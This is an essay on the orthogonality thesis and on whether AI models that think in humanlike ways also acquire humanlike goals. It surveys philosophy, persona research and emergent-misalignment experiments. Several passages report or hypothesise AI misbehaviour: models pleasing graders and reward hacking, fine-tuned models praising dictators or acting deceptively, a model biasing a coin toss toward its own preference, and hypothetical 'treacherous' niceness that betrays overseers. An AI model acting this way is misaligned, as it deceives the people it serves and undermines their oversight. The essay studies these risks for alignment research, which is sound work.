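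A mind with an alien goal may be more or less humanlike. The Babyeaters have honour, friendship and science fiction, and they love the children they eat. They gave up war among themselves after they accepted that someone could make a reasonable mistake. But their thinking is not entirely human. Their sense of honour evolved from the emotions that drove the killing, their word for "good" literally means eating children, and they have no concept of forgiveness. If a species lives by a goal for long enough, the goal will probably reshape its feelings and concepts. The pebble-sorters' thinking may also differ from ours, though less, since people who ate only to sort pebbles would presumably not enjoy a dinner party as we do.

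Steven Byrnes studies a hypothetical AI that learns and plans by the same methods as the human brain. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes its source code as having a slot for a reward function, the rule that determines what the AI finds rewarding, and programmers could put anything in that slot. In people, the equivalent is a set of innate drives, such as the one that makes eating pleasant when we are hungry. Byrnes hopes to give the AI something like the human drives behind sympathy and the desire for approval, while leaving out those that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights. But programmers could leave out all of these drives and reward the AI whenever the number of paperclips went up. If it still learned and planned as people do, it would think roughly like a human while pursuing a goal that no human has.

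### Human goals in an unfamiliar mind

The Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's early writing would have worked for people's good without a human temperament. It had no instinct for retaliation or selfishness.

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), describes how to build something similar from two AIs. The first is an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. The second has ordinary human ability, and its goal is to cure malaria. It asks the Oracle about each possible course of action and chooses the one that would cure the most people. Together they would pursue a human goal using forecasts that no human could follow. Armstrong used this to argue that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, since the second AI's goal could be anything.

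A mind that pursues human goals has to be able to recognize the things those goals concern, such as happiness and dignity. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that took smiles as its measure of happiness might fill the universe with microscopic smiling faces. A Friendly AI would therefore need some human concepts, however unfamiliar the rest of its thinking was. It would not need human feelings, just as a vet does not need to be afraid of fireworks to tell that a dog is terrified of them.

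### The orthogonality thesis, exactly

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This is narrower than the general principle behind these examples, which people often take it to be. He called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", like the axes of a graph, where a point can have any height at any horizontal position. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He avoided "rationality" because some philosophers would not call an agent rational unless its goals were reasonable too.

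The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong wrote that the thesis is false when taken literally. His version excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that the agent would need, for example, twenty years each time it checked what it wanted. It still covers the goal of making paperclips, which is simple and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence.

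Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that hopes for safe AI depend on the thesis as much as fears do, because it is only about which agents are possible. For example, if intelligence forced every mind to care only about its own survival, nobody could build a kind one.

Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form holds that if ordinary reasoning can find ways to achieve a goal, then some possible agent pursues that goal. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to some fact about itself. In support, the article imagines aliens who pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat. A machine that simply likes paperclips has to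 solve the same problem as the paid human, which is to find a plan that results in many paperclips, and the problem is no harder for the machine.

### Level and style

The thesis relates goals to how intelligent an agent is, and not to how it thinks. If somebody ran a copy of a brain a thousand times faster, the copy would get far more done but would think in the same style. Two claims are therefore easy to confuse:

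- For every level of intelligence *l* and every final goal *g*, there is a possible agent with both.
- For every style of thinking *s* and every final goal *g*, there is a possible agent with both.

The claim about levels could be true even if the claim about styles is false. Suppose that minds with a human style could have only human goals, but that searching machines could have any goal at any level of intelligence. Every level could then be paired with every goal, yet no mind that thought like a person could want to maximise paperclips. Bostrom relied on this possibility. He wanted the thesis to survive even if certain beliefs, such as moral ones, could motivate an agent by themselves, so he brought in the system with nothing like human beliefs or desires. That system would preserve the thesis, but we could learn nothing from it about what a humanlike mind could want.

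Some styles of mind limit which goals a mind can have. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a mathematical design for an agent that learns to maximise a reward signal. Its goals can concern only its sensory input, and it would be hard to adapt to the goal of creating huge diamonds in the world. The orthogonality thesis allows for such limits because it requires only one suitable design for each goal. Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, rejects the thesis. He argues that any body is biased toward some goals over others, so intelligence, embodiment and goals are not independent. A bias doesn't make the other goals impossible, but it is a good reason not to assume that every style of mind suits every goal equally well.

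### Humanlike workers for inhuman ends

Armstrong's paper is the fullest early defence of the orthogonality thesis, but he wasn't trying to prove anything about how agents think. He judged intelligence by whether an agent achieves its goals in many kinds of situation, regardless of its internal workings. His first examples are idealised agents such as AIXI, which will pursue any reward signal and don't resemble people at all. Some of his later arguments, however, involve a humanlike thinker pursuing a very strange goal.

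Anyone who thinks that no intelligent system could pursue a certain goal, he argued, must also think that a wealthy human society would fail to achieve that goal even if it were strongly motivated to. That seems absurd. A country that had to make paperclips or perish would make an enormous number of them. But its citizens would be making them to survive, so making paperclips would be an instrumental goal.

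Armstrong tried to turn such instrumental goals into final ones. A person with a gun to their head will work at almost anything, and is no less intelligent than before. He imagined a single AI containing both the gunman and the victim. A crude program counts paperclips and threatens to erase the rest of the system, a mind of human ability that wants above all to survive, if the number doesn't rise. The whole system then pursues paperclips by humanlike thinking, although the part that thinks values them only as a way to survive. He added that a humanlike captive would quickly come to want paperclips for their own sake, which would make the threat unnecessary. The only evidence for this step is a loose analogy with Stockholm syndrome, in which some hostages adopt their captors' goals.

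Armstrong's most direct example is a charity worker obsessed with saving lives in poor countries, who has no wish to meet the people being helped. He suggested operating on this mind to replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". The worker would go on comparing costs, reading reports and winning over colleagues. The example suits his argument because the worker already thinks of the beneficiaries mainly as a number. But Armstrong admitted that the operation was speculative, and the example assumes that someone could remove the old goal without damaging the thinking. Several critics believe that some parts of human thinking would not survive such an exchange, or would undo it.

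### Working out what one wants

People reconsider their goals as well as pursue them. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that an intelligent machine would have to do this too, because even "maximise paperclips" is extremely vague. It leaves open whether staples count, whether clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether something is still a paperclip once the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more paperclips. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

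Petersen proposes that a machine could learn a final goal through coherence, by adjusting its beliefs and possible goals until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond question. He thinks people do the same, as when Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money. His proposal responds to a dilemma that seems to make such learning impossible. If the machine revises its goal to meet some standard, then meeting that standard was already its real goal, and if it has no standard, the revision is arbitrary and it has learned nothing.

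Coherence has to extend over time, so a coherent planner would cooperate with its future selves instead of plotting against them. Petersen borrows an example of the opposite from the philosopher Sharon Street. Her character Hortense has the indifference to future Tuesdays that Parfit described, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified and cancel when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there.

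For software that can copy itself, Petersen continues, there is no sharp line between future selves and descendants, or between past selves and designers. While working out its goal, the machine would therefore consider what its designers intended, and would see that they wanted paperclips somebody could use. The designers' goals are connected to other people's, so the machine would end up looking for the most coherent way to serve everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

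The doubtful step in the argument is the move from understanding the designers' intentions to sharing them. A daughter may know exactly why her parents brought her up to run the family shop, find their plan coherent, and still choose to become a dentist. A mind that seeks coherence also tends to refine whatever goal it started with. When the pebble-sorters gave up heaps of 91, their opinions became more consistent, but they came no closer to human ethics. Petersen concedes that a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering seems possible, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard had argued.

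He also admits that somebody might specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size so precisely that the machine would have nothing left to learn. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. That is high enough to matter for an estimate of risk, but a superintelligence could still quite possibly have an alien goal.

### Knowing what is right

Armstrong quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Skill at chess gives a computer no reason to feed the hungry, but an understanding of ethics might. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung considers the argument that understanding ethics would change what a machine wanted.

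The philosopher Peter Railton takes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that people learn to notice what matters morally together with what matters in other ways. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to as well. Dung grants that a superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers, but argues that it would still need a motive to act on them. If its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would normally expect changing that goal to result in fewer paperclips, so it would keep the goal.

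However, people seem to change their final goals all the time, and Dung offers two explanations of why a machine might not. Perhaps people's real final goals are to satisfy basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and these goals never change. Or perhaps intelligence and goals are independent in AIs but not in humans. The second explanation doesn't help with a mind that thinks like a human, since it would presumably reconsider its goals as humans do. The first is more promising, since even a hunger striker still feels hungry. If paperclips satisfied a mind the way food satisfies people, it could reflect on its life at length and still feel drawn to them.

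Another argument, from the mathematician Olle Häggström, uses metaethics, the study of what morality is. Its first two premises are that there are objective moral truths and that a superintelligence would know them. The third is moral internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. If all three are true, a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right. Dung notes that belief in objective moral truths and moral internalism are both fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward the existence of objective moral truths. For internalism the figure was 41 per cent, and for the opposite view 45 per cent.

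Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists usually accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice but feel no inclination to follow it. They just deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. In the same way, a machine could tell people that killing is wrong and then turn them all into paperclips. An internalist would say that the machine hadn't really meant it, but it would be no less dangerous.

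If the strict form of internalism is true, though, it limits how human the machine's thinking could be, because a mind that made moral judgements in the full human sense would have at least one human motive. But that motive might be weak. Bostrom pointed out that an agent could have another desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do, and people often know what is right but want something else more.

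### Knowing what is relevant

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen objects that real intelligence cannot keep knowledge and values apart. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) applies this to language models, which learn from human text both what people know and what they approve of. A model asked to finish the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will write something like "morally wrong", because that is how people finish it. If asked to design a paperclip factory, he argues, it will never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

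Heylighen thinks that a machine without such values could not function. If a chess game lasts 60 turns with about 30 possible moves at each, there are 30<sup>60</sup> possible games, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>, forms. No computer could score them all. This is a version of the frame problem in AI, the difficulty of picking out the few things that matter from an endless number that might. Evolution solved it for animals by giving them values, so that they notice food and danger and ignore most of the rest. Language models solve it by imitating what people find relevant. An agent that judged everything by the number of paperclips would lose this guidance and face too many possibilities to evaluate.

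Chess is an awkward example for him, because computers have long played it better than any human without examining every possible game. Some of them have learned, without seeing any human games, which positions are promising, meaning likely to lead to a win. An intelligent agent does need a way to ignore most of the world, but what it should notice depends on what it is trying to do. Agents with different goals can still find the same things relevant. A fire inspector and an arsonist walking through the same warehouse will both look at the sprinklers, the exits and the stacks of dry timber.

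The world is much less orderly than a chessboard, so a machine may find no better guide to what is relevant in it than the one humans have worked out. But it could use that guide for its own purposes, as the arsonist does. Human text also contains more bad intentions than Heylighen suggests, such as the plans of murderers in crime novels, and a model has to learn to continue those too. He himself makes an exception for commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment, which might lead a model to propose something he thinks it would otherwise never consider.

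Heylighen himself writes that humanlike reasoning does not "in the least imply a human-like desire for power", because natural selection gave people that desire. If so, a machine could reason like a person and lack at least one important human goal. His main argument may still describe how language models usually turn out, but the orthogonality thesis is about what kinds of agent are possible.

### Making sense of a stranger

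The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could tell what a stranger thinks. Suppose you don't know German and notice that a man named Kurt says "Es regnet" whenever it is raining nearby. You can guess that the words mean "it is raining", but only if you assume that Kurt is usually right about the weather. In general, we cannot work out what people mean without assuming that most of their beliefs are true. In his essay "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson extended this to people's desires. An interpreter tries to find the other person "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. He thought that if we could not make sense of a creature in this way, we would have no grounds for saying that it had thoughts at all. That seems to rule out a recognisable mind with thoroughly alien goals.

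The crew in *The Baby-Eating Aliens* interpret the aliens in this way. Their computer translates the aliens' first message by matching the two species' archives, and the translation includes the line "therefore you eat babies". The crew laugh, and Akon, who is in charge, can't make sense of it. A day later he asks whether there is any reasonable interpretation of the evidence in which the aliens don't eat their children. There is none, because the rest of what the aliens sent fits together too well. They understand stars and probability, they farm and build ships, and they grieve for what they do. Because the two species agree about so much, the crew can tell that they really do disagree about eating children.

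Davidson's argument requires only broad agreement, and an agent with one strange final goal would still have countless ordinary beliefs and instrumental goals. Anyone can understand why the paperclip manager wants wire. The machine that runs an unreadable search is less likely to meet the requirement. It gives an interpreter very little to agree with, so Davidson might have denied that it had a mind.

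The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised a difficulty about the final goal itself. In *Intention* (1957) she imagined someone who says "I want a saucer of mud". When people ask what for, he replies that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. They will try to find out what he sees in it, such as its colour or the pleasure of owning something. If he rejects every suggestion, Anscombe thought, they can no longer understand him as wanting the mud. In her view, a person who wants something must see something desirable in it, though the thing need not be good. Milton's Satan, who says "Evil be thou my good", can explain that he is preserving his freedom by refusing to submit.

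The paperclip manager, who has no further purpose for the paperclips, looks much like the man with the mud. One could reply that the manager tries to get paperclips, and Anscombe herself called trying to get something the primitive sign of wanting it. If "want" is the wrong word, another word can replace it without changing what the manager does. This reply is good enough for the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what agents pursue, but it is less convincing for a mind that is supposed to think like a human. When people feel driven to do something they see no point in, such as checking a locked door for the tenth time, they usually regard it as a compulsion and not as one of their goals.

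The pebble-sorters are a better example than the manager because they see beauty in their heaps, mourn the ones they have to scatter, and regard sorting as the meaning of life. Anscombe's questioner would understand that they saw something in a heap of 103 pebbles, even if he couldn't see it himself. None of these objections rules out a mind that reasons, argues and regrets much as people do but wants something no person has ever wanted, as long as its feelings about what is worthwhile have changed to fit.

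## Whether humanlike thinking is evidence of humanlike goals

A mind could in principle reason like a person and want something no person wants, but we cannot infer from this how often the AIs people actually build would be like that. If the training that gives a language model human ways of thinking also tends to give it human goals, then its humanlike thinking is some evidence that its goals are humanlike.

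### From early concepts to goals

Carlsmith's case for a link between humanlike thinking and humanlike goals depends on the order in which a model learns. During pretraining, a model can't learn to predict human writing well without learning what people mean by honesty, helpfulness and harm. Post-training then rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest. By then the model already has these concepts, so the easiest way for it to behave more honestly may be to use its concept of honesty. A goal formed this way would be about something people care about.

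Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to natural selection, which favoured genes that spread and yet produced people who use contraception. Selection favoured what biologists call inclusive genetic fitness, roughly a person's success in passing on their genes, directly or through relatives. Carlsmith points out that selection could not have made people pursue this goal directly, because nobody had the concept until recently. Selection worked instead through drives such as hunger, lust and affection for children, which usually led to more descendants. Developers who want an honest model are better placed, since the network has the concept of honesty before they start rewarding anything.

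A mind can have a concept without caring about it. Biologists have understood inclusive fitness since the 1960s, but hardly any of them have made maximizing it their goal. Carlsmith could reply that they learned the concept too late to affect their drives, which evolution had already supplied. His argument therefore holds only if an AI has the concept while its goals are still forming, and if training uses the concept to shape them.

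Marks and colleagues give some evidence that post-training reuses features the base model already has. Tools that pick out a base model's internal features usually still work after post-training, and in one study they cite, fewer than 1 per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model. Other researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much the current character resembles an AI assistant. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to the forelimbs of vertebrates, which evolution adapted for different purposes without growing new bones. They add that researchers may find reused features easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

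Even if training reuses human concepts, the resulting goal may not be a human one. The goal of Bostrom's sand-counting AI requires only the human concepts of sand, counting and an island. Several concepts may also fit the same rewards. If people reward answers that seem honest to them, a model could learn to be honest, to seem honest, or to give graders what they like, and pretraining supplies the concepts for all of these. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 suggest that pleasing graders is a real possibility.

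A concept can also change after a goal has formed around it. A commenter on Marks and colleagues' essay quotes a passage from the scenario *AI 2027* in which developers train a model to be honest and then reward it heavily for completing difficult tasks. The model comes to think that it isn't dishonest to use a convenient turn of phrase or to say something it isn't sure is false. Such a model might still sincerely describe itself as honest.

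Carlsmith also notes that fairly basic training methods have produced well-behaved models, and that their good behaviour mostly carries over to somewhat unfamiliar situations. He thinks this is in tension with the idea that the models' thinking is extremely alien. However, he more or less defines being humanlike as this kind of carry-over. By that definition, a model that behaves well in new situations is humanlike whatever its goal is, so its good behaviour can't also show that its goal is human.

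### Learning what people want

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* distinguishes what a mind gets from learning from what it gets from reward, using the example of a man called Ahmed who stands in a queue and gets an ice cream a few minutes later. If you watch him, you learn where the queue leads, what he wanted, and that nobody objected to his being there. None of this gives you a reason to join the queue unless you already like ice cream. Knowing what someone wants doesn't make you care about them either, since hunters and soldiers think carefully about the minds of those they are about to kill.

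Byrnes thinks people find this hard to accept because most of us pick up desires from one another. If somebody you admire starts skateboarding, you may want to try it, but if somebody you despise starts, you may want to try it less. You learn the same fact about skateboarding in both cases, so the fact alone can't explain the difference. Byrnes attributes it to innate social drives, which are part of the brain's reward system. An AI that learned as the brain does but lacked these drives could understand people thoroughly and still treat them as just another complicated mechanism in its surroundings.

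In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested language models for a common human desire, the wish to learn things for their own sake. On each of 144 turns in a potion-brewing game, players chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. They then took a surprise test on all the recipes. The 175 human players were not paid to learn the recipes and did not expect the test, so whatever they learned came largely from their own interest.

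People explored the potions gradually, and their approaches varied. Most of the five models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, either found one recipe that worked and kept repeating it or did surprisingly badly. Results varied little across 50 runs of the same model. Telling GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer as if they were the university students in the original study helped only a little.

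Choosing a potion is very different from having a final goal, and a model that repeats a successful choice may simply have assumed that it was supposed to succeed. Still, Centaur's result is some evidence against the view that a model that learns how humans behave will also acquire human desires. Its developers trained it on the choices people make in experiments, but it did not explore as people do when it had to make its own choices.

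Despite his argument about Ahmed, Byrnes accepts much of the link between humanlike thinking and humanlike goals for today's language models. A person who hears a sentence needs some motive to repeat it, because listening and speaking are different activities. In a pretrained network, predicting the next word and producing it are the same operation. If the network has learned that a person would write "sorry" next, it writes "sorry" without needing any wish to copy people. Byrnes therefore expects the network to acquire humanlike desires and habits too, since they underlie the behaviour it reproduces. He finds it implausible that current models are only acting nice to hide a ruthless scheme.

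### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares make no such exception. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from the online supplement to their book, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in one bar will say. She has to learn how each drunk differs from the others, which a stereotype of a drunk would not tell her. Learning this would not make her drunk, and neither would later performing one of them on stage. If she did get drunk, she might forget which of them she was predicting, so anyone who kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would undo any change that made her tipsy.

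Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a network can learn to predict what people write without thinking as they do. A network trained on people's accounts of psychedelic drugs would predict badly if it started thinking as though it had taken them, since it might then expect an English writer to continue in Chinese. One person can predict another's anger by getting a little angry, because their brains are alike. A network has no human brain to use as a template, so it will probably find another method. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a company training an AI only on the kindest things people have ever written. They say the result might move them to tears, but it would be a performance by something not very human.

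Their argument works for drunkenness because being drunk makes almost any task harder. Being kind does not, so it is less obvious that training would remove kindness. A similar argument does work for pretraining, at least. Suppose half the replies on a web forum are cruel, but a network biased toward kindness gives each reply only a one in ten chance of being cruel. Its average on the −ln *p* score that Binz and colleagues used, where lower is better, would be about 1.2. Predicting the true proportion would lower the average to 0.69. Pretraining corrects errors like this, so a base model should not portray everyone it writes about as having the same values.

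In post-training, developers reward the network for producing the same character in nearly every conversation, so it gains much less from staying neutral than it did before. An actress who plays a drunk can go home sober because she already had a life and wishes of her own. It is unclear whether a network has anything comparable. The representations a network uses to portray emotions also affect its behavior. For instance, when Anthropic's researchers strengthened the "hostile" vector in Claude, its preferences among activities changed.

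Yudkowsky and Soares write that anyone who expects an AI to become like the humanlike character it plays needs a further argument. They are right that the performance alone doesn't show that it will. Researchers who study personas have recently tried to supply that argument by asking whether anything separate from the character is playing it.

### The character and the network

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what is acting when an AI assistant pursues a goal. At one end, the network is a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and the assistant is a friendly mask it wears for its own inscrutable reasons. At the other end, the network is more like an operating system running a simulation, and the assistant is like a person inside that simulation. On this view, only the assistant has goals, and the network is as neutral toward them as the laws of physics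 are toward ours.

The operating-system view draws on the idea of the network as a simulator of characters, which Marks and colleagues credit to several earlier writers, including one who published as janus in 2022. The view fits pretraining well because a network's predictions there have no effect on the text it sees next, so training never rewards it for making that text more predictable. An agent that wanted to predict text accurately would have a reason to do this, perhaps by steering every conversation toward clichés. This changes with reinforcement learning, in which the network's output does have consequences.

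If the operating-system view is right, the actress argument is much weaker, because no separate agent is playing the assistant. The assistant's thoughts and goals would belong to the same character, and someone who knew that character well could predict how it would behave.

Marks and colleagues report some evidence against both extremes. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as though it were part of a computer file. A hidden agent with steady aims might have done something more purposeful. In another test, they wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a task Claude likes and one it dislikes, and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish the user's sentence. The coin usually landed in Claude's favour. In one case the model gave "heads", the preferred result, a probability of 88 per cent and "tails"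 1 per cent. The base model was typically close to even, so post-training had affected more than the assistant's own lines. The network may have acquired the assistant's preferences, or learned to write stories in which things go the assistant's way.

An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character the model produces. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users engaged. The network might learn to switch to a new character whenever the user seems bored. Each character might think and feel just as a human does, and none would want to hold the user's attention, but the whole system would still pursue engagement. Studying any character's thinking would not reveal that goal.

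The characters need not have human goals either. Pretraining text includes stories about robots and paperclip maximisers, and Marks and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Templeton and colleagues that features representing chatbots are often active when a model plays the assistant. Marks and colleagues therefore think it useful to add stories about admirable AIs to the training text. If a persona account is right, a model's goals are more likely to come from human writing, which describes a wider range of goals than humans have.

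### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that this happened in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to a broader set of 48. When Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Other researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

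A persona account explains both results. Someone who secretly puts flaws into other people's programs is more likely than most to have bad intentions, so training on such code makes the assistant more like a person with bad intentions. A teacher who writes the same code for a class gives no sign of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches bullying, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting. In a related experiment, training a model to use outdated names for birds led it to state that the United States had 38 states, as though it were the nineteenth century.

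One commenter on the essay objected that a persona account could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless or poorly trained, so if the models had stayed pleasant, someone could have said they were playing well-meaning but bad programmers. A co-author replied that Betley's examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, and that only the change from the original model matters. If 1 in 1,000 programmers is malicious, but 1 in 100 of those who write code like this is, the model should become noticeably more malicious while most of its answers remain harmless, which is roughly what happened. The commenter was still right that correct predictions made in advance would be more convincing than explanations afterwards.

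Several studies have looked inside the network for features that correspond to a bad character. According to Marks and colleagues, researchers found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that becomes more active after such training and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four openly available models and found that the training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model could make up to 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text that best matched these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

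Nadaf tried to find the relevant part of a model before anyone had trained it to misbehave. He gave a model the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity reflected how it represented the speaker. The differences formed a similar pattern across four unrelated topics. When Nadaf blocked this pattern during training on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern he had found to the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

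These results come from one fairly small model that had already gone through post-training, so they can't show that the pattern came from pretraining. Blocking the pattern also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so it is harder to say that Nadaf isolated the broad one. Nadaf's models trained on flawed code did not give more misaligned answers than those trained on the educational version, contrary to Betley's original result.

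This research gives Carlsmith's side considerable support. The training examples concerned only code or medical advice, so a model could have learned to be bad at just that one thing. Instead, it often changed in the way a human reader would expect of a bad person, which suggests that human ideas of character shape how training affects behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice changed in nearly the same internal direction. They later argued that models learn the broad change more easily than the narrow one. This supports the premise that later training builds on what a model has already learned.

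Pessimists can point out that only a few thousand examples changed the models' apparent values, without noticeably changing their ability to hold a conversation. If an assistant's good aims belong to just one of many characters the model could play, developers could replace them by accident, and the new character might think in just as humanlike a way as the old one. A villainous character's goals would at least be human in origin, which is some evidence against the goal claim, but they could still be harmful.

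It is also uncertain whether these models have acquired a character at all. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on six kinds of harmful material and compared how it behaved with how it described itself. Some versions behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned. Others produced harmful answers but described themselves as well-intentioned AI systems. The second group is not necessarily alien, since people can be hypocrites too, but its behaviour fits less well with the idea that training simply selects a villainous character.

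Two rival accounts give damage to the model a larger role. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to erosion of the internal structures that earlier safety training built. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model's handling of personas partly breaks down, in addition to any shift toward a worse persona. If damage explains most of the effect, the bad answers reveal less about how a model's goals form. Even if the persona account is right, praising a dictator in one answer out of twenty does not show that a model is trying to achieve anything.

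### Training that goes beyond human text

Byrnes accepts a link between humanlike thinking and humanlike goals only for models that get their abilities mainly by imitating people. To illustrate the current balance between imitation and later training, he guesses at a network's chance of producing a difficult mathematical proof. It might be 10<sup>−50</sup> before training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after training on human preferences, and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. On these invented figures, pretraining raises the chance by 47 orders of magnitude, and later training raises it by about 2.5 more.

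That is a reasonable way to think about where an ability comes from, but it is less helpful for goals. Writing a proof requires an enormous amount of knowledge, while emergent misalignment suggests that switching from one available character to another may require very little new information. A short period of training could therefore change a model's goals while leaving almost all of its humanlike thinking in place.

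In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects later training to erode the good behaviour that comes from human text. He divides a base model's possible behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as rudeness or nonsense. The shares might be, say, 60, 5 and 35 per cent. Training on human preferences removes most of the rudeness and nonsense but doesn't distinguish between the two sorts of niceness, so their ratio stays at twelve to one. Training that rewards success by any means then favours the treacherous sort, because lying and cheating sometimes work. Byrnes doesn't know whether developers could avoid this effect entirely, but he thinks they could reduce it, for instance by fixing tasks that reward cheating.

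Byrnes's 2026 dialogue *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* extends the argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI). He imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and opening it to find that they have invented new sciences, as humanity did with no outside teacher. He argues that imitation could not get them that far. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks this would have to depend on whether the ideas achieved something the AIs wanted, and that the influence of human text would fade over the centuries.

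A commenter asked why AIs could not imitate the way humans invent things, including the social instincts that restrain human inventors. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but is not good at imitating how the person changes during that month. The question is a good one, because people pursue ambitious aims and not all of them become ruthless. If AIs could learn from experience as people do and keep a humanlike character, they might go far beyond human knowledge and still have recognisable goals. Byrnes's view depends on there being no way to make AIs learn like this unless researchers deliberately develop one.

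*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account for present models but questions whether a good character would survive a large increase in capability. Human text contains no real example of a benevolent superintelligence, so the network would have to extrapolate how the assistant would behave once it was far more capable than anyone described in that text. People who became wiser over thousands of years would revise their values through experience and reflection. A model that became more capable by solving many programming and mathematics problems for reward would change by a different process, and could end up with different values even if it had started with the same ones.

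One reply to this essay was that the motives developers had strengthened earlier would mostly persist as a model improved, and that it would not suddenly notice it was superintelligent and have to guess how to behave. Another was that people who enhanced their own minds would also have no superintelligent role models. Both replies are fair, but neither shows that a persona's values would develop as a person's would. Marks and colleagues are uncertain too. They did not find the persona model any less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they expect that much larger increases could give a network goals that do not belong to any persona.

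### What seeing the thinking adds

In a hypothetical group of 200 advanced AIs, 100 have humanlike goals and 100 do not. Of the first hundred, 95 think in humanlike ways, and so do 80 of the second. An AI picked at random has a 50 per cent chance of having humanlike goals. If it thinks like a human, it is one of 175, of which 95 have humanlike goals, so the chance rises to about 54 per cent. If the numbers were 90 and 30 instead, it would be one of 120, of which 90 have humanlike goals, and the chance would rise to 75 per cent.

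Bayes' rule gives the general method:

odds after seeing the thinking = odds before × (chance of humanlike thinking if the goals are humanlike ÷ chance of humanlike thinking if they are not).

The ratio in brackets is about 1.2 for the first set of figures and 3 for the second. All these numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement is mainly about how often an AI with *nonhuman* goals would think like a human anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares would set this figure high for language models, at least when humanlike thinking is judged by what a model writes, because a model could write like a human without sharing human goals, just as an actress can play any part well. Heylighen would set it low because he thinks that models absorb human values along with human knowledge.

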